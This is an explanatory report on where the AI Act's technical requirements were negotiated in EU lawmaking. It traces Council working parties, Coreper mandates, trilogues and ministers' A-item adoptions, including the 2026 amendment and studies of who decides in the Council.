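# Where technical AI safety requirements are negotiated in EU lawmaking

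## The EU lawmaking procedure and the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of AI uses, sets technical requirements for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and places separate duties on the companies that build large general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, in which ministers of the member states legislate, then had to agree on one identical text. (The Council is not the European Council, the summit of heads of state or government.)

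Much of the technical wording took shape in smaller meetings that the treaty article on the procedure does not provide for. National officials went through the proposal article by article in Council working parties. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, was the level between those officials and the ministers. Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission then looked for a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

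### The procedure in the treaty

Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission submits a proposal. Parliament adopts a position at first reading and sends it to the Council. If the Council approves that position, the proposal becomes law in Parliament's wording. Otherwise, the Council adopts its own position and sends it to Parliament for a second reading.

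From here on there are deadlines. Parliament has three months to respond to the Council's text. If it approves the text, or simply lets the time run out, the Council's version becomes law. Parliament can also reject the text, which ends the matter, or amend it. The Council then has three months to accept all of Parliament's amendments by qualified majority, which normally means at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If it does not accept them all, a Conciliation Committee with equal numbers from each side has six weeks to agree a joint text, and both institutions have six more weeks to approve it. Otherwise the proposal falls. (Either institution can stretch the three-month periods by a month and the six-week periods by two weeks.)

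The European Parliament and the Council can reach agreement most easily at first reading. Neither faces a time limit at that stage, according to Parliament's guide *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, and Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast. To amend or reject the Council's text at second reading, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720.

The Commission has more influence than a mediator when Parliament and the Council negotiate, because it keeps some power over its proposal after submitting it. It may alter the proposal until the Council has acted, and outside conciliation the Council can amend the proposal against the Commission's wishes only by unanimity.

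### The procedure in practice

Parliament and the Council start work on a proposal in parallel, and the Council often finishes first. Its working parties and Coreper prepare a "general approach", the position the Council agrees before negotiating with Parliament. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings for six months, then negotiates from that text.

In Parliament the proposal goes to a lead committee. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's report and later leads the negotiations, while each of the other political groups appoints a "shadow rapporteur" to follow the file. The committee's report can serve as the mandate, which is the position that negotiators take into the talks. The committee's decision to negotiate goes to a plenary vote only if at least one-tenth of Parliament's members ask for one. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing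 from Parliament's research service, counts 187 committee mandates between 2019 and 2024. Members challenged 20 of them in plenary, and every challenge failed. The plenary can also amend the proposal and send it back to the committee for negotiation, as it did with the AI Act.

Trilogues come next. If the negotiators reach a provisional deal, the committee votes on it as a whole, Parliament adopts the agreed text as its first-reading position, and the Council approves that position unchanged. The law is therefore formally adopted at first reading. The presidents of the two institutions then sign it, and it is published in the EU's Official Journal.

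Once negotiators have reached a deal, the formal reading may add little, as the 2026 amendment of the AI Act shows. Parliament adopted its own amendments on 26 March 2026, then replaced them on 16 June with a new first-reading position. The European Parliament (2026) attached a note explaining that this position corresponds to the final act because Parliament and the Council had already agreed. Members may still table amendments to such a deal, but if one passes, the negotiators have to go back to the Council. In a 2018 case about access to trilogue documents, the EU's General Court observed that most deals pass largely intact and described trilogues as decisive phases of the legislative process.

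### Where trilogues came from

The treaties provide for readings and conciliation but do not mention trilogues. The closest thing trilogues have to a legal basis is Article 295, under which the three institutions consult each other and may arrange how they cooperate.

Trilogues are usually traced to the early 1990s, when Parliament first gained the power to legislate jointly with the Council. According to Del Monte, the first meetings took place under the German Presidency of 1994, and trilogues became standard practice under the Spanish Presidency of 1995. At first, negotiators used them to prepare for conciliation. The Amsterdam Treaty, signed in 1997, then allowed Parliament and the Council to conclude a law at first reading, and trilogues moved to the start of the procedure. The institutions later wrote down parts of the practice in a 2007 joint declaration, a 2016 agreement on better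 lawmaking and successive revisions of Parliament's rules. The number of meetings and how negotiators run them still depend largely on habit.

Rugge (2025), in *A Historical Reconstruction*, argues that trilogues began earlier. Parliament gained its first budgetary powers in the 1970s, and in 1975 the three institutions set up a conciliation procedure for laws with large costs. Delegations from Parliament and Council met, and the Commission helped them towards agreement. The word "trilogue" first appeared officially in the French version of a 1982 declaration on the budget. The disagreement over dates is partly about definitions, since Rugge counts any reasonably regular three-way body that exists to prevent deadlock. The 1975 procedure was also much weaker than later trilogues. The Council could ignore the outcome, and a former president of Parliament compared the procedure to an appeal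 for clemency. Trilogues grew as Parliament's powers grew, because each new power gave the Council another reason to bargain. This history makes it harder to see them as a shortcut invented in the 1990s to save time.

Parliament and the Council now adopt most files at first reading. In the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, the latest for which Parliament has published figures, they adopted 86% of files this way, down from 89% in the previous term. The other 14% ended at "early second reading", where Parliament accepts the Council's first-reading position without amendment, usually because the two sides have agreed it beforehand. No file reached conciliation.

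By Del Monte's counts, about 72% of the files in that term went through a trilogue, down from about 93% in the previous one. People sometimes confuse this share with the 86%. The number of files that needed no trilogue rose from 28 of 401 to 118 of 415, mainly because the institutions made more use of the urgent procedure and of codifications, which tidy up existing law. A contested law such as the AI Act is among the 72% that went through a trilogue.

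### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act has 13 chapters and 113 articles. On its page *AI Act*, the European Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from uses that the law forbids to uses that it does not regulate. Chapter II now contains nine prohibitions, including bans on social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Chapter III covers high-risk AI systems and contains most of the technical requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in an annex. The listed uses include exam scoring, sorting job applications and credit scoring. Chapter IV sets transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. The remaining chapters mostly cover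 support for innovation, supervision and penalties.

For high-risk systems, Articles 8 to 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act's official name, require:

- a risk-management process that runs through the system's whole life;
- controls on the quality of training and test data;
- technical documentation and automatic logs;
- instructions for the organisations that use the system;
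- human oversight;
- adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Providers of general-purpose models must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", based partly on whether their training compute exceeds a threshold. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

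The AI Act's first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Its technical requirements for high-risk systems do not begin to apply until December 2027.

The dates below for the original law come from European Sources Online. The date of the proposal comes from Pingen's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), and the start date of the amendment comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

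| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal in trilogue |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the deal |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | Official Journal publishes the law |
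| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the amendment |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the amendment |
| 29 June 2026 | Council adopts it |
| 24 July 2026 | Official Journal publishes it |

The June 2026 adoption dates come from the notes to the amendment itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May instead, apparently in error.

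Under the treaty, Parliament adopts its position first. For the AI Act, however, the Council had its position ready six months before Parliament did, and negotiators had settled the substance before either institution held its formal first reading in spring 2024. To see how a requirement changed, a reader has to compare the Commission's proposal, the Council's general approach, Parliament's 2023 position and the final law, along with any surviving drafts from the months in between.

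### What counts as dilution

Critics of the AI Act often argue that negotiators "watered down" its requirements. To make that claim testable, this report defines dilution as a change from a named earlier text that makes a duty cover fewer actors, require less of them, apply later, or move to a less binding instrument.

In 2022 the Council diluted the Commission's proposal by narrowing the definition of an AI system to software developed through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based methods. This change left simpler programs outside the law.

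According to the Council of the EU's press release on the general approach, *Council of EU* (2022), ministers had made many of the requirements for high-risk AI systems "more technically feasible and less burdensome", for example on data quality. The press release is not enough to establish how much less a provider would have to do, which requires comparing the articles side by side.

The test of instrument and date covers changes that weaken a duty without altering its wording, such as moving it from the law into voluntary guidance or delaying its start. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. This counts as dilution relative to the 2024 law regardless of the reason, which legislators said was that the technical standards companies needed were late.

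A change can meet the definition whether or not it was wise. The definition also does not give each text a single score, because one text can move in both directions. For example, the general approach narrowed the definition of AI but extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies.

Whether the AI Act was diluted also depends on which earlier text it is compared with. The Commission in 2021 and the Council in 2022 did not list as high-risk the recommender systems that decide what users of large social media platforms see. Parliament added them in 2023, according to the official summary of its vote, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), but the final law leaves them off the list. This clearly dilutes Parliament's text, because the companies running these systems avoid the high-risk requirements it would have imposed, but it does not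 weaken the Commission's or the Council's text.

The Commission's proposal classed every AI system with a listed use as high-risk. The Council added an exception for systems unlikely to cause serious harm, and the final law also has one. The final law is therefore weaker than the Commission's proposal on this point, but whether it is weaker than the Council's text depends on the exact wording of the two exceptions. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so every duty in the final law's chapter on them is an addition to that proposal.

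None of the three texts is a neutral baseline for judging how negotiations changed the AI Act. The Commission drafted its proposal expecting others to amend it, and did so more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The positions of Parliament and the Council are opening bids. Where Parliament asked for more than the Council, any compromise will look like dilution to Parliament and tightening to the Council, even if both sides negotiated as expected. The claim that the Act "was watered down" therefore can't be checked unless it specifies which text the Act is being compared with. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) gives such a baseline when it describes the Council's text as more business-friendly than the Commission's.

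## Council working parties and the ambassadors' committee

National officials spent about 19 months on the Council's general approach to the AI Act, mostly in a working party that normally handles telecommunications law. They had been through the articles several times before ministers met to adopt the approach in December 2022.

### Who sits in a working party

Each member state sends policy specialists to a working party. Some come from national ministries and others from their country's permanent representation, its embassy to the EU in Brussels. The Commission also has a seat, as Häge explains in *Decision-making in the council of the European Union* (2008). An official from the country holding the Presidency chairs the meeting, with help from the Council's secretariat and legal service. A meeting takes half a day or a full day, and a proposal often needs several.

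The officials try to settle as much as they can before the file goes to Coreper. If they agree on everything, the Presidency lists the file as an "I" item, and Coreper approves it without discussion. Otherwise, it becomes a "II" item and Coreper debates it. Coreper can also send a file back to the working party with new instructions, and a difficult file can move between the two several times. Häge was writing before the Lisbon Treaty changed the EU's procedures in 2009, but the division between "I" and "II" items has lasted. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022) of Coreper's meetings that November lists the "I" items on one line and the discussion items separately after it.

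Coreper meets in two parts. The ambassadors sit in Part 2, which covers general and foreign affairs, finance and justice. Their deputies sit in Part 1, which covers most other subjects, including telecommunications. Part 1 sent the AI Act's general approach to ministers, according to the cover page of the Council of the EU's note of 25 November 2022. The deputies, rather than the ambassadors, therefore prepared the Council's position.

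### The AI Act in the telecommunications working party

The Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society began discussing the AI Act in April 2021, under the Portuguese Presidency. The main record of what followed is a series of progress reports, beginning with the Slovenian Presidency's, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). (Most Council notes on the file carry this same title, so it is easier to tell them apart by date.)

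Slovenia held eight meetings between 6 July and 16 November 2021, at which the Commission presented the whole proposal and delegations gave their first reactions. On 5 October, Slovenia asked for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 member states replied. It used the replies to draft a first, partial "compromise text", the Presidency's rewritten version of the proposal. This text covered Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes, and delegations received it at a ninth meeting on 30 November.

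France took over in January 2022 and rewrote the rest, Articles 8 to 85, in instalments. France's May 2022 progress report to the Council gives dates for 11 meetings between 11 January and 17 May. The 7 April meeting was held jointly with justice and home affairs experts, who had their own concerns about police use of AI.

The Czech Presidency then produced at least four further versions. It presented the second compromise text on 20 July (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*). Part of the third version went to the working party on 29 September (Agence Europe, *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action*), and a fourth version followed in October (International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Council of the European Union nears final AI Act text*, 2022). After one more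 round of written comments, the Presidency sent out the final version in mid-November and asked Coreper to endorse it on 18 November (Table.Media, 2022).

| Presidency | Working party meetings with a known date | Compromise texts |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, July to December 2021 | 9 | First text, Articles 1 to 7 |
| France, January to June 2022 | 11, up to 17 May | First text, Articles 8 to 85, in instalments |
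| Czech Republic, July to December 2022 | 4 | Second, third, fourth and final texts |

The French and Czech figures are minimums. France planned more meetings for June, including one on a second version of the articles on innovation. The Czech count includes only a policy debate on 5 July and the meetings on the second, third and fourth texts, the last on 25 October.

### How an article changes

The secretariat gives delegations a table with the Presidency's text on the left and space beside each paragraph for new wording and comments. It then merges the replies so that everyone can see what each government wants. For the second Czech text, member states had a little over six weeks to reply, until 2 September 2022.

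The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a merged table from the 2026 amendment, contains comments from 21 delegations. Estonia rewrote a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a law, to keep companies responsible for teaching their staff about AI. It also entered a "parliamentary scrutiny reservation", meaning that its government had not yet committed itself because the national parliament was still examining the proposal. Germany called its views preliminary. Delegations could not add or delete rows and had to fit any new provision into an existing cell. The secretariat made this rule so that it could merge the files, but the rule also makes each round of comments follow the structure of the Presidency's draft.

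Such comments helped change the rule on training data. The Commission's 2021 proposal required the data sets behind high-risk AI systems to be free of errors and complete. A number of delegations wanted this to apply as far as possible rather than absolutely, and the Council of the EU's Slovenian report describes the absolute version as "almost impossible to meet in most scenarios". France then reworked the article and counted data quality among the requirements it had made "less stringent or burdensome". The final law requires error-free and complete data "to the best extent possible". This is weaker than the Commission's proposal, but it is harder to judge how much protection was lost, since hardly any provider could have met the original rule.

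France also narrowed the risk-management article, wanting providers to deal only with risks linked to a system's development that they could realistically address. By 2023 the Council's negotiating text limited the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The working table attached to the Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023 shows that negotiators had provisionally accepted the sentence setting this limit, which is now in Article 9 of the law.

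Not all of the Council's changes to that article survived. Its version of the first risk-management step covered only the system's intended purpose, leaving out the foreseeable misuse that the Commission had included in a separate step. The draft agreement in the September table restores misuse, in wording close to Parliament's. Working-party changes to the same article can therefore either survive into the law or be dropped in the talks with Parliament.

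### The Presidency's drafting role

The Presidency convenes the meetings, largely controls their agendas, and decides which of the delegations' comments to take up. According to Häge's *Political attention in the Council of the European Union* (2016), planning starts years before a country takes the chair. A single official at that country's permanent representation handles day-to-day scheduling and divides scarce rooms and interpreters between competing working party chairs.

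The clearest example from the AI Act is the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The Czech government wrote it in June, before its Presidency began, to prepare for the meeting on 5 July. The government chose four issues to discuss: the definition of an AI system, the classification of high-risk AI systems, enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. For each, it listed numbered options and asked delegations to pick.

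Delegations could return to the Commission's definition, keep the one in the current compromise, narrow the definition to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, or narrow it to machine learning alone. None of the options was broader than the Commission's proposal. About two weeks after the meeting, the Presidency presented its second compromise text, which narrowed the definition to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. The general approach kept a close version of that definition.

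The Presidency may only have been following the delegations, although its influence looks strong. In the options paper, it wrote that "a large number" of member states found the definition too broad. A month earlier, the French Presidency had attributed the same complaint to "some" of them. It is unclear from the two documents whether more governments had complained in the meantime or the Czech Presidency was describing the objections more forcefully. The new definition met little resistance. At the July meeting, only the Netherlands spoke out against the second text, because it found the definition was now not concrete enough, according to a Euractiv report cited in Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high risk*.

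The Danish Presidency used the same method for the 2026 amendment. It asked whether the delay to the high-risk requirements should depend on a Commission decision that standards and other support were ready, in a discussion paper for a meeting on 15 December 2025, *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (Council of the EU, 2025). One alternative was a timeline that did not depend on whether the support was ready. The second compromise text, written two months later under the Cypriot Presidency, had fixed dates, which Denmark and Ireland welcomed in their written comments. Presidencies evidently plan these exchanges across the handover that takes place every six months, since Denmark wrote that the answers would help Cyprus prepare its first text.

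The papers show that the Presidency chooses the questions and writes the possible answers, but not how often delegations would have reached a different result without those questions and answers. To measure the Presidency's influence properly, a researcher would need to know what each government wanted before it saw the options.

### How Coreper gives and revises a mandate

Before the Presidency concedes anything to Parliament outside the Council's agreed position, it goes back to Coreper for a revised mandate. For the AI Act, Coreper revised the mandate on 14 July and 29 September 2023.

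The September revision followed the usual sequence. Between 12 and 20 September, the Spanish Presidency consulted the telecommunications working party on all the compromises planned for the next trilogue. On 25 September it sent its note to Coreper, which met on 29 September. The trilogue opened on 2 October.

In the first of the note's two main parts, the Presidency lists articles that negotiators had already agreed at technical level and asks Coreper to confirm them. Green rows in the attached table are provisionally agreed, and yellow rows still need a final check by Parliament. In the second part, the Presidency covers three open topics: the classification of high-risk AI systems, the list of high-risk uses, and the scope of the law. For each topic, it proposes text, explains how the text differs from the Council's or Parliament's position, and asks whether delegations can accept the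 change. At the end of the note, it invites Coreper to "indicate flexibility" on these questions.

"Flexibility" here means permission to concede. For example, the Council's position exempted micro and small companies from the high-risk category when their AI assessed people's credit or priced life and health insurance, but Parliament wanted no exemption. The Presidency proposed to drop it, arguing that the harm to an individual does not depend on the company's size. This concession made the law stricter than the Council's text.

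The trilogue on 2 and 3 October settled none of the three topics. The Presidency consulted delegations again between 4 and 12 October, partly in working party meetings and partly informally, and sent Coreper a follow-up, the Council of the EU's note of 17 October 2023. On classification and the list of uses, it planned to return to Parliament with the mandate it already had. It asked for new flexibility on one topic, the testing of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions:

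| | Council's position | Presidency's request, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Tests may start unless the authority objects within 30 days | The authority must approve, but 45 days of silence counts as approval |
| Length | Up to 12 months | Up to 6 months, with an extension of 6 more after notice to the authority |
| Inspection | No specific powers | Authorities can demand information and inspect without warning |

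Most of these changes again made the text stricter. For instance, one gives an authority more time to stop a test before its silence counts as approval.

The October note contains no legal wording on general-purpose models or prohibitions. The Presidency described "potential landing zones" (possible areas of agreement) and asked for early feedback. Staff would draft articles only after the political negotiators had discussed them, and Coreper would then receive another request for a revised mandate before the trilogue on 6 December. Governments could therefore influence a technical rule before anyone had drafted it, but they had only a summary and could not yet check the details.

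These notes also warrant some caution, because the Presidency writes them to win support. In October it claimed to have addressed "all concerns expressed by the delegations". By the end of November, France, Germany and Italy did not support its approach to foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

Coreper's own minutes add little. In the Council of the EU's record of a November 2022 meeting, an entry on another law notes only that the committee "agreed on a revised mandate for the forthcoming trilogue". Documents of this kind show what the Presidency requested and whether Coreper agreed, but not which governments hesitated.

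### A different body for the 2026 amendment

The Antici Group (Simplification), not the telecommunications working party, led the Council's work on the 2026 amendment. The Antici Group consists of the ambassadors' close aides, who normally prepare the meetings of Coreper Part 2. In February 2025 the Presidency proposed a special formation of the group to handle the Commission's "omnibus" packages, which each amend existing laws to reduce burdens on business. The Council of the EU's *Antici Group on simplification* (2025), which contains the terms of reference, places this formation under the General Affairs Council and gives Coreper Part 2 a coordinating role.

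The Antici Group (Simplification) handled the amendment, as the agenda for its 1 April 2026 meeting confirms (Council of the EU, *Meeting of the Antici Group (Simplification)*, 2026). The first item was Parliament's position on the AI amendment and an update on the opening trilogue, and the second was food and feed safety. The group also received the Danish discussion paper and the table of national comments. Notes on the amendment still carry the telecommunications code, but it comes after the codes for simplification and the Antici Group.

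The change affected who attended meetings. The standard format allows each member state one permanent delegate and one subject expert, with a second expert only where needed. An AI specialist could still attend, and under its terms of reference the group should draw on delegates who work in the relevant field. But the group's purpose is simplification, and its regular members cover subjects ranging from pesticides to data protection. This may have made governments more receptive to lighter duties, but the documents do not prove it, because the Commission had designed the proposal to reduce burdens before the group saw it.

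The group also worked much faster than the telecommunications working party had. The secretariat opened the consultation on the second compromise text on 18 February 2026 and closed it on 26 February. The third text was the Council of the EU's note of 5 March 2026, and Coreper agreed the negotiating mandate on 13 March. The group hurried because the high-risk requirements would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August. Still, Estonia was working out its national position only about two weeks before Coreper agreed the Council's.

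Coreper then revised the mandate much as it had in 2023. In a Council of the EU note of 17 April 2026, ahead of Coreper's meeting on 22 April, the Presidency again marked agreed rows in green and asked for confirmation. Coreper gave the Presidency flexibility on the open points but also set "red lines", concessions that the Presidency could not make. Almost all member states opposed Parliament's demand to move some or all product laws to the part of the annex where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly.

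After the trilogue of 28 April failed, the Presidency set out four options, in increasing order of concession, in the Council of the EU's note of 30 April 2026. Option A was to keep the compromise package it had already offered Parliament. Option B would add a deadline for the Commission to deal with overlapping rules, and Option C would also cover more of the providers' duties. Option D would move the law on machinery to the other part of the annex, a limited version of what Coreper had just opposed. The Presidency was therefore asking for room to cross one of the red lines in a mandate agreed two months earlier. Negotiators reached a deal, and Coreper confirmed the agreed text on 13 May, according to the Council's information note of that date.

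### What meeting records can show

The largest dataset on working parties covers 72,277 meetings of 437 working parties and subgroups between 1995 and 2014. Häge compiled it from the Council's meeting calendar, which he obtained through requests for access to documents. Foreign affairs accounted for 35.2% of the meetings and telecommunications for 1.2%, or 870 meetings, which is about 44 a year for all telecommunications files. By that standard, 11 meetings on the AI Act in just over four months is a lot, although some of them may also have dealt with other laws.

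Meeting time is a reasonable measure of attention because rooms and interpreters are scarce and many delegates have to travel. But the calendar records only dates and half-day slots, so it cannot show how long officials spent on training data, who persuaded whom, or who changed an article. Häge also sorts meetings by the name of the working party, assuming that most working parties deal with a narrow subject. The Antici Group (Simplification) is an exception. Häge's method would probably count its work on the AI Act as general affairs, so the telecommunications figures would understate the attention AI law received.

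Calendar data also do not show whether officials mainly defend national positions or work together to find workable wording. The written comments from 2026 contain some of both. Belgium supported Spain's proposal for a new prohibition but did not want it to delay the rest of the amendment. Finland opposed anything that would slow the amendment down, while Ireland backed the prohibition and asked for careful drafting. These are national positions, but most come with practical advice on the text. Officials may bargain harder in meetings or on the phone than in a polite, formal comment table.

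### AI expertise in the delegations

Häge describes working party members as experts in their group's policy area. For the AI Act, that area was telecommunications and the information society, and expertise in it doesn't guarantee experience with machine learning.

The ways delegations could get technical help are better documented. In 2021, Slovenia ran five online workshops for experts from national capitals, with agendas matching the working party's meetings. A sixth covered policing and justice. The European Central Bank presented its opinion to the working party in February 2022. After the law entered into force, Brussels-based telecommunications attachés heard from a Danish standards organisation, the Commission's AI Office and the chair of the AI Board, which brings together national authorities. That session is listed in the Council of the EU's *Attaches of the Working Party on Telecommunications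 and Information Society* (2025), a meeting agenda for 23 September.

Some of the drafting shows technical understanding. Delegations recognised that data sets can rarely be free of errors, and France's text allowed for conflicts between requirements, such as accuracy and privacy protection. Other ideas came from product regulation. For one of its classification options, the Czech Presidency suggested starting from guidance on medical software to decide when an AI system's output matters enough to make the system high-risk.

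None of this shows how many delegates had trained or tested an AI model. The Slovenian report gives the dates and subjects of the workshops, but not attendance figures or participants' backgrounds.

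## A items, B items and how much ministers decide

Only ministers can adopt a law for the Council, even if officials have already agreed every word of it. The ministers' agenda therefore separates "A items", which officials have settled and ministers adopt together without debate, from "B items", which still need discussion. Ministers adopted both the AI Act in May 2024 and its amendment in June 2026 as A items. The ministers who adopted the amendment were responsible for employment and social affairs.

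When ministers adopt an A item, they may simply be approving what officials settled, or they may be formalizing a decision they made themselves months earlier. Researchers' estimates of how often ministers themselves decide range from about 10% to 74%.

### From agreement to adoption

A file reaches ministers as an A item if it passed Coreper as an "I" item, or if Coreper debated it as a "II" item and settled it. It reaches them as a B item only if neither the working party nor Coreper has agreed on it.

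For the final adoption of a law, the Council's secretariat writes a single "I/A" note to Coreper and the ministers. In its 22 June note on the 2026 amendment, the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the secretariat explained that Parliament had voted for the agreed compromise, which "should, therefore, be acceptable to the Council". It asked Coreper to suggest that ministers approve the law as an A item "at a forthcoming meeting". Coreper agreed on 24 June, and ministers adopted the law on 29 June.

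The note did not say which ministers would meet, because the Council is legally one body whichever ministers attend. Officials often use the next available meeting to save time. Häge (2008), in *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?*, gives the example of agriculture ministers adopting a law on asylum.

Officials also plan these adoptions in advance. The Council of the EU's *Provisional List of 'A' Items* (2024) included the AI Act on 6 May, nine days before Coreper approved it and 15 days before ministers adopted it. That list covered items that "may appear" on the final one. An update of 17 May, the Council of the EU's *Addition No 1 to Provisional List of 'A' Items* (2024), added the date of Coreper's approval.

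### What can still change

By this point the wording is effectively fixed, because Parliament has already voted and any change would mean a second reading. But ministers do adopt corrected and revised versions of the documents along with the list, as the Council of the EU's *List of Adopted 'A' Items* (2024) shows for the meeting that adopted the AI Act.

A government unhappy with the text can attach a statement to the minutes. On 14 May 2024 the secretariat circulated one from Austria in an addendum to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). An addendum to the same draft, dated the following day, also included one from France.

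According to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024), Austria considered the exceptions allowing police to use live facial recognition and similar systems in public "too far-reaching". It also wanted to ban emotion recognition and the identification of people from recorded footage, rather than class them as high-risk. Austria's *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024), a German-language statement apparently prepared for Coreper's meeting of 2 February, opens with the same paragraph. Austria had therefore kept its objections on record for three and a half months while the text went through its final steps.

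Governments can also vote against an A item or abstain. At the June 2026 meeting, three countries opposed a law on farmers' contracts and three abstained, but it passed because it needed only a qualified majority. A minister or the Commission can also stop an A item from being adopted, at least for that day, by asking for it to be taken off the agenda. Under the Council's Rules of Procedure, the item is then removed unless the Council decides otherwise. Items can also be withdrawn in Coreper. A Council record of Coreper's June 2025 meetings lists four withdrawn "I" items.

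### Counting who decides

The best-known estimate comes from the political scientists Fiona Hayes-Renshaw and Helen Wallace, who wrote in 1997 that ministers were involved in only 10 to 15% of Council decisions, while working parties settled about 70% and committees such as Coreper the rest. They called these figures "hearsay evidence", and a later author traced them to one member of Coreper. The figures have no stated period and no definition of a decision, but textbooks and journal articles repeated them for years.

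Other researchers counted agenda items. Van Schendelen used the agendas of agriculture ministers, Gomez and Peterson used those of foreign ministers, and Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace followed in 2006 with agendas from every policy field. Andersen and Rasmussen instead traced 43 environmental laws through Council documents, and van den Bos asked experts where the most important choices had been made in 74 decisions that mattered to the Netherlands.

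Häge combined the two approaches by tracing 180 laws from 2003, drawn from every policy field, through all three levels. The sample contained only binding laws, and the study followed each one only to the end of the Council's first reading. A Commission database showed when ministers had discussed a law. For laws that ministers had not decided, Häge used Council notes and Coreper agendas. He counted a law as decided by Coreper if Coreper had discussed it as a "II" item just before adoption, and as decided by the working party if it had passed as an "I" item.

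This produced two measures, one based on the last level to discuss the law before its adoption and the other on the highest level to discuss it at any time. The table gives Häge's results beside the earlier figures, as Häge reports them. (Häge recalculated the 2006 percentages because the published ones appeared to be wrong.)

| Study | What it covers | Officials | Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace, 1997 | Insider's estimate, no stated period | 85–90% | 10–15% |
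| Van Schendelen, 1996 | Agriculture agendas, 1992–93 | 87% or 65% | 13% or 35% |
| Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace, 2006 | All agendas, last quarter of 2004 | 66% | 34% |
| Gomez and Peterson, 2001 | Foreign ministers' agendas, 1995–2000 | 48% | 52% |
| Van den Bos, 1991 | 74 decisions, 1987 | 53% | 47% |
| Andersen and Rasmussen, 1998 | 43 environmental laws, 1993–94 | 26% | 74% |
| Häge, last level to discuss | 180 laws of 2003 | 65% | 35% |
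| Häge, highest level to discuss | The same 180 laws | 52% | 48% |

Several of these counts put the officials' share at about two thirds, but that share may include laws settled by Coreper as well as by working parties, because an agenda shows only that an item arrived settled. Häge credits working parties with 43% of laws and the senior committees with 22% when counting by the last level to discuss a law, and with 31% and 21% when counting by the highest level. Häge recommends treating each level's two figures as a range, because ministers may discuss a law without deciding anything, and the last body to handle it may only make minor changes.

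### Why the counts differ

Much of the confusion comes from A items that ministers had already decided. Ministers often reach a "political agreement" on the substance, lawyers and translators finish the text, and the law comes back weeks later as an A item. Of the 63 laws that Häge credits to ministers, 59 took this route. A researcher who counts agenda items would record each of these laws twice, once as the ministers' decision and once as the officials', and so understate the ministers' share.

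Van Schendelen's two figures differ for another reason. Agriculture ministers decided only 13% of the items on their agendas, but the share rises to 35% if it includes items they discussed without deciding.

The agenda counts also cover resolutions and other texts that are not law. Including them probably makes little difference, since Gomez and Peterson counted them, van den Bos did not, and their results are only five points apart. Some of the disagreement between the counts remains unexplained. For foreign ministers, the 2006 count gives 31% and Gomez and Peterson's gives 52%, although both used the same method.

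In Häge's sample, ministers generally decided a smaller share of laws in policy fields that produced more of them, perhaps because they had less time for each. The exception was transport, telecommunications and energy, where ministers decided 14 of 21 laws and had discussed all 21 at some point. General affairs ministers decided one of ten laws.

All these figures treat a law as a single decision, which is their main weakness for studying technical requirements. If ministers settle one disputed article and officials settle the other hundred, the whole law counts as decided by ministers. Häge acknowledges that this exaggerates the role of ministers. Practitioners reply that officials keep to technical details and leave politically sensitive questions to ministers, but Fouilleux and colleagues, in a 2005 study that Häge discusses, found no clear line between the two. In the AI Act's definition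 of an AI system, for example, a choice between programming techniques also decided which companies the law would cover.

A minister who never discusses a file in Brussels may still control it from home, because members of working parties and Coreper act on instructions from their governments. The minister may have reviewed those instructions closely or hardly looked at them, and none of the counts measures how involved the minister was.

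### Parliament's power and the role of ministers

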